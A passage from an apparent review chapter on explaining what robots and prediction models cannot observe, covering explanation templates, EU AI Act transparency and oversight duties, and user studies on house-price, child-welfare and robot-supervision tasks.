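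A visual display is useful when the limit on what a policy can observe is spatial, as with a robot's narrow field of view. *SENSAR* (Cleaver, Muhammad and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that draws a robot's sensor readings over the real scene on a phone, tablet or headset. Red markers appear wherever the robot's laser scanner detects something solid. In one demonstration, the scanner malfunctioned, and a wall that the viewer could see had no markers on it. The robot planned a shorter route through the wall and hit it. Cleaver and colleagues argue that someone watching only the robot would have struggled to find the cause.

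The viewer still has to notice that markers are missing and know that the robot treats an unmarked wall as open space. One line of text could supply this: "If a wall has no red markers, stop the robot, because it will try to drive through it."

### Templates that draw on a planning model

Some explanations can come directly from the system's calculations. A POMDP, the model of partial observability introduced earlier, includes the probability of each sensor reading in each situation. A planner that uses one also keeps a belief, a probability for each situation the robot might be in.

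Wang and colleagues used this to generate sentences for a simulated robot that scans buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals. Its human teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. For each part of the model, the researchers wrote a sentence with blanks, which software fills in while the robot runs. The table shows what the same templates might produce for the belt robot if it used such a planner.

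| Part of the model | Content of an example message from the search robot | Possible content for the belt robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | The doctor's office seems safe | Collect this object |
| Belief | 67% confidence in that assessment | 80% chance that the object is green |
| Likely outcomes | 33% chance of injury without protective gear | 20% chance of collecting a red object |
| Current observation | The sensors have detected traces of chemicals | The camera shows an object, with no colour |
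| Sensor reliability | Image processing misses gunmen 30% of the time | The camera misses red 100% of the time |
| Rewards | Protective gear will slow the teammate down a little | Collecting earns 0.2 on average |

The message about sensor reliability is the closest to an observational-limit explanation. The software fills it in by adding up the probability of every reading other than "gunmen" in the situations where gunmen are present. The message about confidence is easier to act on, but it doesn't indicate which sensor is at fault, so it is little help to someone repairing the robot.

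The model can also be used to search for unobserved features. Let O(o | s) be the probability of observation o in situation s. The sensors carry no direct information about a feature if

O(o | s) = O(o | s′) for every o, whenever s and s′ differ only in that feature.

For the belt robot, colour meets this condition even when the two suppliers use different boxes, because repainting an object doesn't change its box. The robot's belief about colour still depends on the box, so the software should check that belief before reporting that the robot knows nothing about colour.

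These sentences are only as accurate as the model behind them. If dirt on the lens raises the real miss rate from 30% to 50%, the message will still show 30% until someone updates the model. A designer who left weight out of the model will never get a sentence about weight. People also have to write the phrases for each setting. Kraske and colleagues calculate their comparisons automatically, but they wrote their example explanations themselves and leave the translation into plain language to future work.

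A template cannot be filled in directly from a policy trained end to end, because the policy stores no table of sensor errors or labelled probability that the object is green. The policy is a network that turns camera images into movements, and training adjusted its weights only to improve those movements. A network with memory may carry something like a belief in its internal activity, but somebody has to find and label it, and methods such as MIND succeed only for some concepts. A developer could build a POMDP of the belt and fill in the templates from that, but the explanations would describe the developer's model, which the policy may not follow.

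For a learned policy, the explanation has to come from tests. The Generative Error Model can suggest the missing feature and the implicit assumption, and a blind spot map can suggest the situations. A person who knows the workplace has to supply the cue and the action.

### Errors in the content and how to catch them

A true statement about a sensor can lead to a wrong prediction if a proxy already carries some of the missing information. Suppose the belt robot has learned to collect only the first supplier's objects. It still can't see colour, but it now collects a red object only once in every 40 objects on the belt. Its main error is to leave the second supplier's green objects, which are 32.5% of everything that passes. An operator with the instructions above would watch for collected red objects and ignore the green ones left behind, even though that error is far more common. Wang and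 colleagues' search robot also has a microphone, which may pick up a hostile conversation when the camera misses a gunman, so "the robot cannot detect gunmen" would be too strong. Testers can check for such proxies by counting the policy's errors for each value of the missing feature in ordinary cases, where the proxy is present. They should then break the link between the proxy and the feature, for example by swapping the boxes, to find out what happens when the proxy fails.

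Another error is to list the known gaps in a way that makes the list look complete. An operator who reads only about colour may assume that the robot handles heavy objects well, though nobody has tested it with any. Adding "there may be other limitations" is honest but too vague to help. It is better to state what the tests covered: "We tested colour, size and position, but not weight." The operator should also record every failure and mark those that no listed limitation explains. If she records 40 failures in a month and the list explains 28, the other 12 may include a gap that nobody has identified.

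Explanations also go out of date. If the factory installs a colour camera and retrains the robot to use it, an operator with the old instructions will waste time removing red objects. The result is worse if the share of red objects rises above a quarter and the developer retrains the colour-blind robot on the new mix, because the robot may then refuse everything while the operator still expects it to collect everything. Each explanation should therefore list the policy and sensor versions it applies to and any assumptions about frequencies. When any of these changes, someone should repeat the test with a red object and a green one, and withdraw the explanation if it no longer matches the result.

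A language model that writes the explanation may also invent a cause. Asked why the robot collected a red object, it might answer that glare hid the colour. An operator who doesn't know that the camera is black and white would find this reasonable and adjust the lamps. To guard against this, the developer can let the model choose only from limitations that tests have confirmed, with "cause unknown" as an option. An investigator can also test an explanation by changing only the supposed cause. If the robot still collects red objects in soft light, glare was not the reason. Tests of this kind corrected the invented $10,000 threshold in Gao and colleagues' business software. Before relying on such a model, the developer should try it on failures with known causes, including some unrelated to missing information, such as a loose gripper, and count how often it wrongly attributes those to a missing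 input.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, although the relevant articles, 13 and 14, do not apply yet as of October 2026. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The current text of *Article 13*, on the European Commission's page, requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, capabilities and performance limitations, including the accuracy deployers can expect and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also disclose any "known or foreseeable circumstance", in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health,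 safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must include specifications for the input data.

Article 13 doesn't mention unobserved features or implicit assumptions. A provider that knew its robot collected red objects would probably have to disclose this as a circumstance that affects accuracy, and anyone who sells a black-and-white camera for sorting by colour could foresee the error. But a specification of the input data could be little more than a list of inputs. The article also requires the instructions to describe any changes to the system that the provider had planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, as well as necessary maintenance, including software updates.

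Instructions that reach the deployer may never reach the person at the belt. The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers the people who oversee the system. Providers must supply it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
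- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the instructions must describe them. This comes close to requiring a cue and an action, but the article doesn't prescribe wording or a way to test whether overseers have understood.

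An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, kept the wording of both articles but changed when they apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the regulation, explains that delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance made compliance more burdensome than expected.

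A system already on the market before its compliance date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also covers systems that pass from one provider to another, for instance because a second company has substantially modified them. The original provider must then inform the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

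The belt robot would probably count as machinery, which the amendment moved to the part of Annex I that already covered cars and aircraft, where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add to the machinery regulation health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. What the robot's maker has to disclose will depend on how the Commission words those requirements.

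## Evidence from people who use a model's predictions

An accurate explanation may not improve people's decisions, so researchers have to test it on people. The most direct tests of whether naming unobserved features helps involve predictive models, which estimate something like a house price and leave the decision to a person. Unlike the belt robot's policy, which collects a red object unless somebody stops it, a predictive model has no effect until a person uses its estimate. That person can also take her time, so a prompt that helps her might not help a driver who has two seconds to take over.

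The advantage of these studies is that researchers can delete a column from the model's data, show that column to the participants, and randomly choose which participants to tell about the deletion. They also know the true price, so they can measure exactly how far off each participant's estimate was.

### Telling people what a price model leaves out

For *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues recruited 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses in an unnamed town. For each house, participants saw eight features and a model's estimate. They learned the true price after each of the first 12 predictions but not after the last 12, and the main results come from those last 12. Everyone earned $6, and the most accurate tenth earned another $6.

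The researchers withheld three of the eight features from the model: a rating of the house's material and finish, the number of full bathrooms, and the type of heating. The model was 69.77% accurate, compared with 80.63% for a version that used all eight features. Participants never saw that version. To prevent people from succeeding with a rule like "always go higher than the model", the researchers chose houses so that adding the missing features would raise the estimate for half of them and lower it for the rest.

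Of the three features, the rating improved the model's accuracy the most, by 6.23 points. Adding bathrooms improved it by another 4.64 points, and these two gains together account for the whole difference between the two versions. Heating added only 0.80 points because the model's other inputs already contained most of the same information.

A control group received no prompts. Another group read a notice once, before starting, saying that the model lacked these three features. The remaining participants read the same notice and then saw the three features highlighted in yellow for every house, with a reminder that the model did not have them and the advice "You may want to take this into consideration".

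The repeated prompts changed how people combined their information. Holstein and colleagues tried to reproduce each participant's predictions with a formula that used only the model's estimate and the three missing features. The formula's mean squared error was almost half as large for the group with repeated prompts, which suggests that these people relied more on the model and the missing features together. A single prompt at the start had no comparable effect.

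A prediction can follow that formula closely and still be wrong, so the researchers also measured accuracy. People in every group did better than the model alone, by $17,841 per house on average. The table shows this advantage for each group and the change in error relative to the control group. The changes are in standardised units, with standard errors in brackets, and a negative number means less error.

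| Prompts | Advantage over the model, per house | Change in error, less experienced | Change in error, more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17,466 | – | – |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 | +0.035 (0.018) | −0.028 (0.058) |
| At the start and for every house | $20,226 | −0.009 (0.018) | −0.087 (0.054) |

Overall, neither kind of prompt improved accuracy significantly. The repeated prompts may still have helped, but any benefit was probably modest. Errors in that group were about $2,800 per house smaller than in the control group, with an uncertainty range from roughly $6,000 smaller to slightly larger.

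### How prior experience changed the response

Participants rated how much time they had spent browsing homes for sale. About 172 answered "A lot" or "A great deal", and the other 492 or so counted as less experienced.

The experienced participants accounted for the whole improvement in the formula's fit. Without repeated prompts, many of them apparently ignored the model and made their own predictions from the features. One who had read the single notice wrote, "The model predictions did not help my own predictions at all", and gave the missing information as a reason. With repeated prompts, experienced participants' predictions fitted the formula about as well as everyone else's. But each group had fewer than 60 experienced participants on average, and squared errors weight wild guesses heavily, so a few people could account for part of this change.

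Among less experienced participants, the single notice increased error, perhaps by $3,000 to $4,000 per house. These participants also predicted higher prices overall than the control group. This is consistent with raising every estimate after learning that the model was missing something, even though half the estimates should have been lowered. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice may have reduced trust in the model without showing people how to correct its predictions, and that the reminders avoided this by keeping the specific features in view.

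The evidence for this harm is weak. The effect is just under two standard errors by the rounded figures, and it is one of several comparisons. The regression, as written in the paper, accounts for differences between houses but not between people. Each person's twelve predictions tend to share a bias, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors. It would be reasonable to repeat the experiment before advising anyone against a single briefing.

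### Would people have found the gaps anyway?

Holstein and colleagues think accuracy did not improve because participants could find the useful features without help. Eight features are few enough to scan, and the feedback on the first 12 houses showed people where the model went wrong.

Some of the results support this. The control group gave substantial weight to bathrooms and to the rating, and beat the model by a wide margin. Across all groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features when they described their method. One person in the control group had a rule of going above the model's estimate when the rating was higher than 6 and below it otherwise. Less experienced people mistakenly used the type of heating during training because of the prompts, but had stopped by the test phase, apparently because of feedback.

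But people can use a feature without realizing that the model lacks it. Anyone who has looked for a home knows that bathrooms add value, and may adjust for them without thinking about the model's inputs. Two control participants who noticed that the model was often wrong said they relied on the number of bathrooms and the year the house was built. The model already had the year, so these two probably hadn't worked out what it was missing.

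The prompt may also have given too little information. It listed the unobserved features but left out the model's implicit assumption about them, the direction of the error and the size of the correction. One experienced participant filled in the assumption, writing that they "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing features, and then adjusted up or down from there. Other participants may have known that the model ignored bathrooms but not how many dollars to add for one.

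The house-price experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, because it varied neither the number of features nor the feedback. An experiment with 40 features and no feedback could. If people did not need the prompts because the gaps were easy to find, the same prompts should help in that experiment. If the prompts failed because they gave no amounts, they should fail again unless someone adds the amounts.

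### Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline

Some real workplaces lack the conditions that may have made the prompts unnecessary. In the child-welfare service that Holstein and colleagues describe, a worker answers calls about possible maltreatment and decides which ones should lead to an investigation. A model estimates the risk from administrative records. The worker has access to hundreds of features, and she also hears what the caller says, which the model does not receive.

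Holstein and colleagues summarise several field studies of these workers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers did not follow the model's scores blindly. They also used other information, which made them more likely to avoid errors of omission, where a child needed an investigation but the score alone would not have led to one. So people can partly correct for information a model lacks, even if nobody has told them what is missing.

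In interviews published by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022, call screeners said they were unsure what information the model had. They wanted the software to help them understand how that information related to their own. Some were more aware than others that the model had no access to the call. Two workers who hear the same alarming detail could therefore treat the same score differently if one assumes the score already reflects it.

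Experience on the job may not settle the question. Participants in the price experiment learned the true price within moments, but a screener learns the result of an investigation only if someone opens one. If she dismisses a call that the model rated as risky, she may never find out whether she or the model was right.

Repeated prompts could therefore plausibly help at the hotline, but the field studies did not test any. Researchers observed what workers did and asked what they wanted. It's also harder to write a useful prompt about a phone call than about a bathroom. A caller's hesitation is hard to record on a form, and Holstein and colleagues cite research in which experts who tried to write down their criteria shifted to ones that were easier to express but less reliable. They also warn that a prompt might draw attention to impressions on which people are biased. For example, a doctor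 may misread the emotional state of a patient from a different background, and a reminder that the software cannot register emotion could lead her to give that misreading more weight.

### Why a fixed compromise goes wrong

Someone who knows exactly what information a model lacks must still decide how much to adjust its prediction. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people tend to use a shortcut called naive advice weighting. A person makes her own prediction, then takes a weighted average of it and the algorithm's. She uses the same weight every time, whether or not she has valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

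Suppose a valuer uses a price model whose inputs don't show whether a house has been renovated. Renovation adds $60,000 to the price, and one house in four is renovated. The model prices unrenovated houses exactly right. The valuer notices renovations, but she overestimates the price of every house by $20,000.

| | Unrenovated house | Renovated house | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True price | $200,000 | $260,000 | – |
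| Model's estimate | $200,000 | $200,000 | $15,000 |
| Valuer's own guess | $220,000 | $280,000 | $20,000 |
| Halfway between the two | $210,000 | $240,000 | $12,500 |
| Model's estimate, plus $60,000 if renovated | $200,000 | $260,000 | $0 |

Splitting the difference moves the valuer away from the model on unrenovated houses, where it was right, and keeps her too close to it on renovated ones, where she knew better. She could still easily conclude that this is sensible, because the halfway figure is better on average than either the model's estimate or her own. Even with the best constant weight, which gives three quarters to her own guess, the average error is $11,250.

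The algebra shows why. If m is the model's estimate, h is her own guess and w is the weight she gives it, her final answer is

(1 − w)m + wh = m + w(h − m).

She corrects the model by a fixed share of her disagreement with it. That disagreement mixes what she knows about renovation with her habit of overestimating every house, and a constant weight cannot separate the two. She would do much better to estimate only how much the renovation changes the house's value. Even if she thought it was worth $40,000 instead of $60,000, her average error would be $5,000.

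Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this shortcut in an online experiment where people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The researchers found that participants tended towards the shortcut and that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. People got better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and by how much. A list of inputs is a fairly weak explanation, but it can be enough for someone who already knows a particular fact and only needs to check whether the algorithm uses it too.

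It isn't clear why this disclosure helped when the prompts about house prices did not. People may have found the algorithm's inputs harder to guess in the demand task, which would make both results consistent with Holstein and colleagues' explanation. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and neither experiment was designed to explain the other's result.

In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. The valuer, for example, would start from $200,000 and adjust only for the renovation.

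*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* applies a similar idea by asking people how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and it does not use, rather than asking them for a forecast of their own. The paper proves, for simplified mathematical models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The intuition is that people who estimate only the adjustment avoid the mistakes they could make about location, size or anything else when forecasting a whole price.

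Naive weighting also affects how to read older experiments. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict apartment prices with help from either a transparent model that used two features or an opaque one that used eight. The average weight participants gave the model's advice did not differ significantly between the two. Seeing the model's workings may have made no difference, or it may have helped people judge when to rely on the model, which the average weight would not show. If the valuer made the ideal correction for every house, she would give the model 100% weight on three of every four houses and 25% on the fourth, an average of about 81%. A colleague who gave it 81% every time would have the same average weight and an error of about $14,100 per house.

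### What a photograph adds

Holstein and colleagues' price experiment varied what people were told about the model but gave everyone the same information about the houses. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, told all participants that the model had no access to photographs of the houses, and showed the photographs to only about half of the participants. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of having the extra information, not the effect of being told that the model lacks it.

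The model estimated the prices of 15 houses in southern California from the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants first made their own estimate. They then saw the model's estimate with a range showing its uncertainty, and adjusted it as well as they could. The researchers recruited 120 people and analysed the answers of 101, after excluding those who entered impossibly high prices or whose answers were outliers. The table shows the average error, which was $163,080 for the model's own estimates.

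| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own estimate | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model's estimate after the person adjusted it | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photograph improved significantly on the model's predictions, by about $15,000 per house. People without it had no clear advantage over the model, which makes sense because they could add only general knowledge.

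The photograph reduced the error of people's own estimates by $50,772 but that of the adjusted estimates by only $12,086. People may have learned some things from the photograph that the model could already estimate well from the table, such as whether the house was in an expensive area. They may also have failed to use all the information in the photograph once they had the model's number. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

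*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) divides such gains into two components. One comes from relying on whichever of the person or the model is more accurate in each case. The other arises only when the two together produce a better answer than either would alone. In the renovation example, the model alone has an average error of $15,000. Using the model's estimate for unrenovated houses and the valuer's for renovated ones would reduce this to $5,000. The valuer can remove the remaining error only by adding her knowledge of the renovation to the model's estimate.

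Hemmer and colleagues report in the same article that giving people a photograph the model lacked increased both the potential for the first kind of gain and the gain that people achieved. They also note that in the vast majority of earlier experiments, people working with a model did worse than the model alone. The two house-price experiments are exceptions, and in both, people had relevant facts the model lacked. Private information seems to be a good way for a team to beat a model, though a team can also do so because the person is better at interpreting the same facts.

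### When the model already knows part of it

The valuer's $60,000 correction works because the model has no information about renovations. Suppose it also receives records of building permits, which often accompany renovations, and so already estimates the renovated house at $250,000. If she adds the full $60,000, her answer is $50,000 too high, whereas the model's estimate alone would have been only $10,000 too low.

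Holstein and colleagues call this double counting. They did not observe it in their experiment, but the feature most likely to cause it was heating type, which participants could easily learn to ignore because 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type. They also point out that the risk is hard to assess in practice because the features a model lacks are often unrecorded. The valuer could deal with this by recording renovations for a few dozen houses. The right correction is the model's average error on renovated houses, which may be much less than a renovation is worth.

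Experts seem to make this mistake too. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists who received AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and ignored the overlap between the two. The working paper concludes that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

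Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, but almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases.

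This arrangement could work badly when a model is missing a feature. Like the car near the ambulance, the price model is just as confident about a renovated house as about any other. If the valuer's firm sent her only the cases where the model was uncertain, she might never correct its prices for renovated houses. The firm would have to select cases by some sign of renovation, such as a permit or a note from whoever visited the house.

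*Warnings and Endorsements* deals with cases whose features fall outside the range of the training data, which software can detect more easily than missing information. In its experiments, warnings and endorsements together reduced people's deviation from the best possible prediction by 49%. These warnings could flag an unusually large floor area, but not a renovation that nobody has entered in the data.

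*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In this model, the AI's usefulness depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows, so an accurate AI may be of little use to someone who has the same information. A re-analysis of four earlier tasks in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) is consistent with this, although four tasks are not many. People tended to improve more with the AI's help when its information added more to what their decisions already reflected.

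*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers software that chooses which features to show a person when the designer doesn't know what else she knows. If she combines information by the rules of probability, the designer can plan as if she knew nothing more, because extra knowledge can only reduce her expected squared error. The paper shows that this guarantee does not extend to people who combine information naively. For example, the valuer who adds $60,000 for the renovation to an estimate that already reflects the building permit would have been closer to the true price if she had never noticed the renovation.

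## Evidence from people who supervise robots and software agents

Someone supervising a robot has to judge whether it is about to fail and then respond, while someone using a price model only has to correct a number. Researchers have measured how explanations affect this by asking people to predict what a robot could do, recording whether they made the right decision, asking them to identify the cause of a failure, or collecting ratings of trust or usefulness. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

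### Guessing what a robot can see

A robot's field of view is a convenient limit to test because it has exact edges. In an augmented-reality study, Wang and colleagues had 41 people aged 18 to 30 build a model aeroplane with parts and tools from a cluttered table in front of a Pepper robot. Each person needed four objects, one at a time, and had to decide whether the robot could see each one. If they thought it could, they asked the robot to hand the object over. Otherwise they said they would get it themselves. The experimenters did not tell participants whether they were right.

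Headsets could add one of four indicators to the scene. The first made the robot's eye sockets look deep enough to limit its view to the camera's 54.4 degrees. The second placed blocks beside its eyes, the third extended these blocks from the head to the table, and the fourth put blocks on the table at the edges of the camera's view. Everyone made one decision without an indicator, one with the deeper sockets and one with the blocks beside the eyes. For the last decision, about half the group had the extended blocks and the rest had the blocks on the table.

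| Indicator | Correct decisions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 | 66% |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 | 85% |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 | 71% |
| Blocks from head to table | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 | 95% |

Two of the objects were always in Pepper's view, one never was, and one was in view half the time, so someone who always assumed that Pepper could see the object would be right about 62.5% of the time. People without an indicator did little better, and the blocks beside the eyes may not have helped at all. To use those blocks, a person has to extend an angle from the robot's head to a table in front of it, which is hard to do by eye. People using the blocks on the table didn't have to do this.

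Wang and colleagues compared each result with a coin toss, but did not test whether people were more accurate with each indicator than with none. People were most accurate with the blocks on the table, by a margin that is probably too large to be luck. However, they always used these blocks last, after three rounds of thinking about what Pepper could see, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

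The four people who were wrong with the extended blocks took the panels for cones of vision and concluded that Pepper could see only what was behind them. Virtual objects in this headset are slightly transparent, so the tools behind the panels showed through. These four people's average confidence was 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.57 for people who were wrong without any indicator. A short label such as "Pepper cannot see behind these panels" might have prevented the mistake.

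This experiment measured both a prediction and a decision, since people had to choose who would get the object. Of the studies here, it comes closest to directly testing an explanation based on observational limits, although the limit it covers is unusually easy to draw.

### A scout with a faulty camera

The other Wang and colleagues, who generated explanations from a planning model, tested them on people working with the simulated search robot. They recruited 220 people online and analysed results from 202 of them. Each person carried out three missions, with eight buildings to search in each. Putting on protective gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

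Some people worked with a robot that was always right. Others worked with one whose faulty camera failed to detect gunmen, so the robot sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some groups received only the robot's verdict on the building. Other groups also received its chemical sensor and camera readings, those readings plus what its microphone had picked up, or its confidence as a percentage. The table shows the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

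| Added to the robot's verdict | Correct decisions | Successful missions | Decisions that followed the robot | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9% | 52.2% | 74.2% | 4.31 |
| Chemical-sensor and camera readings | 74.0% | 43.0% | 77.0% | 4.28 |
| Those readings and the microphone's | 87.0% | 93.7% | 81.5% | 6.07 |
| Confidence | 91.9% | 97.0% | 84.6% | 6.15 |

The microphone readings and the confidence figures each led to significantly more correct decisions and successful missions than either of the other options. When the robot was always right, no explanation made a significant difference.

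People could work out from the chemical-sensor and camera readings that the camera was faulty. But the camera reported no gunmen in safe buildings and also in some dangerous ones, so knowing about the fault didn't help anyone tell the two apart. The only safe response was to wear the gear every time. By contrast, when the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, people had a reason to wear the gear in that building.

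The confidence figure worked similarly, falling when the faulty camera's reading conflicted with another sensor's. If the camera had been the robot's only sensor, the figure would have been no more help than the confidence of the car near the ambulance, because a confidence figure can warn people about missing information only if the robot's other input gives some sign of it.

No group received the sentence stating how often the camera misses gunmen, which comes closest to an observational-limit explanation. The microphone reading is partly more evidence about the building, so it would help even someone who had never questioned the camera's reliability. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from a warning about the case in front of them, but not how much a general statement of the robot's limits would help.

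The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers added the microphone and confidence explanations in a second round, with new participants, after the first explanation had failed. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations, so those who remained in the explanation groups may have been more patient than average. Neither is likely to account for a rise in successful missions from about half to well over 90%.

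The trust ratings would be misleading on their own. People who saw confidence figures trusted the faulty robot almost as much as people on average trusted the perfect one (6.15 and 6.46). This would normally suggest overreliance, but their decisions had improved. They also felt that they understood how the robot made its decisions, although the figures contained no information about that.

### Finding the agent that cannot see its own ship

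*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people had to discover an agent's limitation. The researchers trained two agents to play *Space Invaders*, a game in which the player's ship shoots at rows of aliens and takes cover behind barriers. For one agent, they masked the part of the screen that showed its own ship. With enough training, that agent scored about as well as the normal one.

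The researchers had first tried hiding other parts of the game from agents. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers, so people could easily tell that something was wrong. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were during training. This suggests that some observational limits are obvious from behaviour, while others have no effect as long as the hidden information stays the same.

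Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a sensor malfunction, and asked which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Thirty-six chose the right agent, but none identified the ship, which was the correct answer. If those 36 had picked one of the four objects at random, about nine would have been right, so watching the agents seems to have misled people about the cause. One of them suspected the barriers because they had more damage on the ship's side.

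Participants then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Half saw counterfactual states, which are computer-generated images that change the scene as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. The other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently. In both groups, the display highlighted the differences from the original scene. Participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, looked at a tally of their answers, and answered the original questions again.

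| Type of image | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Also identified the ship, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, with a small change | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Similar real frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The fall from 19 to 14 was not statistically significant, but the real frames didn't help much. They often differed from the original in many ways at once, with several aliens gone, for example. In some, the ship had also moved, which hid the flaw. In the generated images for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, because its position had no influence on what the agent did. A separate group of 30 people rated the generated images as less realistic than real ones, at 4.0 against 4.97 out of 6, so a small, relevant change seems to matter more than realism.

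Getting 18 correct answers out of 30 is impressive because the explanation never mentioned the ship. But people knew in advance that one agent had a sensor fault, and they had only four objects to choose from. Diagnosis is much harder for an operator who doesn't suspect a fault. Olson and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to predict when the agent would lose or to take over from it.

### Choosing a repair when a robot stops

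Robots often fail visibly, by stopping halfway through a task, and the person nearby then needs to know why. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), participants watched a simulated robot try to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons. For example, the object might be hidden, too far away or missing, or the robot's controller might have a fault. Participants had to identify both the cause and the right repair.

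The researchers recruited 80 people, excluded ten who had answered perfectly before receiving any explanation, and analysed the remaining 70. One group never received an explanation. The explanations given to the other groups always included the action that had failed, such as "could not find the object". Some also gave a reason ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last action the robot had completed, or both.

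People identified the cause better when a message included a reason than when it did not (p = 0.014) or when they received no message (p = 0.001). People given a reason also chose the repair better than people given no message (p = 0.007), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over messages without a reason. When a fault left no visible sign in the scene, people who received both the reason and the last completed action chose the repair significantly better than people who received nothing.

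Identifying the cause was an easy test, because someone who has just read that an object is hidden from view mostly needs to recognise the same answer in different words. Choosing the repair requires a further step, so it is better evidence that an explanation is useful. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

Explaining a failure by saying that an object is hidden from view may also require information that the camera image doesn't contain. If milk is missing from the image, it could be behind a cereal box or in the fridge, and the image may be the same in both cases. The person choosing a repair needs to know which is true, because the two call for different repairs. In a follow-up, Das and colleagues trained a network to write the explanations and told it which objects were in the area and where. A simulator can supply this information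 even for a hidden object, but a real robot might need another camera or a person who can look behind the box.

The network's messages matched the correct one about 82% of the time on average when the researchers moved the task to a simulated office. In a second experiment, with 41 people, the best version of the network improved participants' diagnoses compared with no explanation. Its effect on choosing repairs just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060). The researchers found no significant difference between its messages and hand-written ones, but the groups were again too small to show that the two were equally good.

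### Warning before a failure

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared a message given after a robot's failure with one given before it. Their robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a container for the parts of a gearbox kit. Its software included monitors called assumption checkers, which test the assumptions in the robot's plan, such as that the bin of screws is still where the camera last detected it. If a check fails, the robot can explain the problem before it attempts the action.

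The researchers analysed answers from 186 people, each of whom watched three online videos. In each video, the robot ran into a different problem and gave a different type of message. In the basic message, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive message, given after the failure, it named the action that had failed. In the proactive message, given earlier, it explained the reason. The table shows how many people chose the right cause from a list.

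| Problem | Basic message | Reactive message | Proactive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
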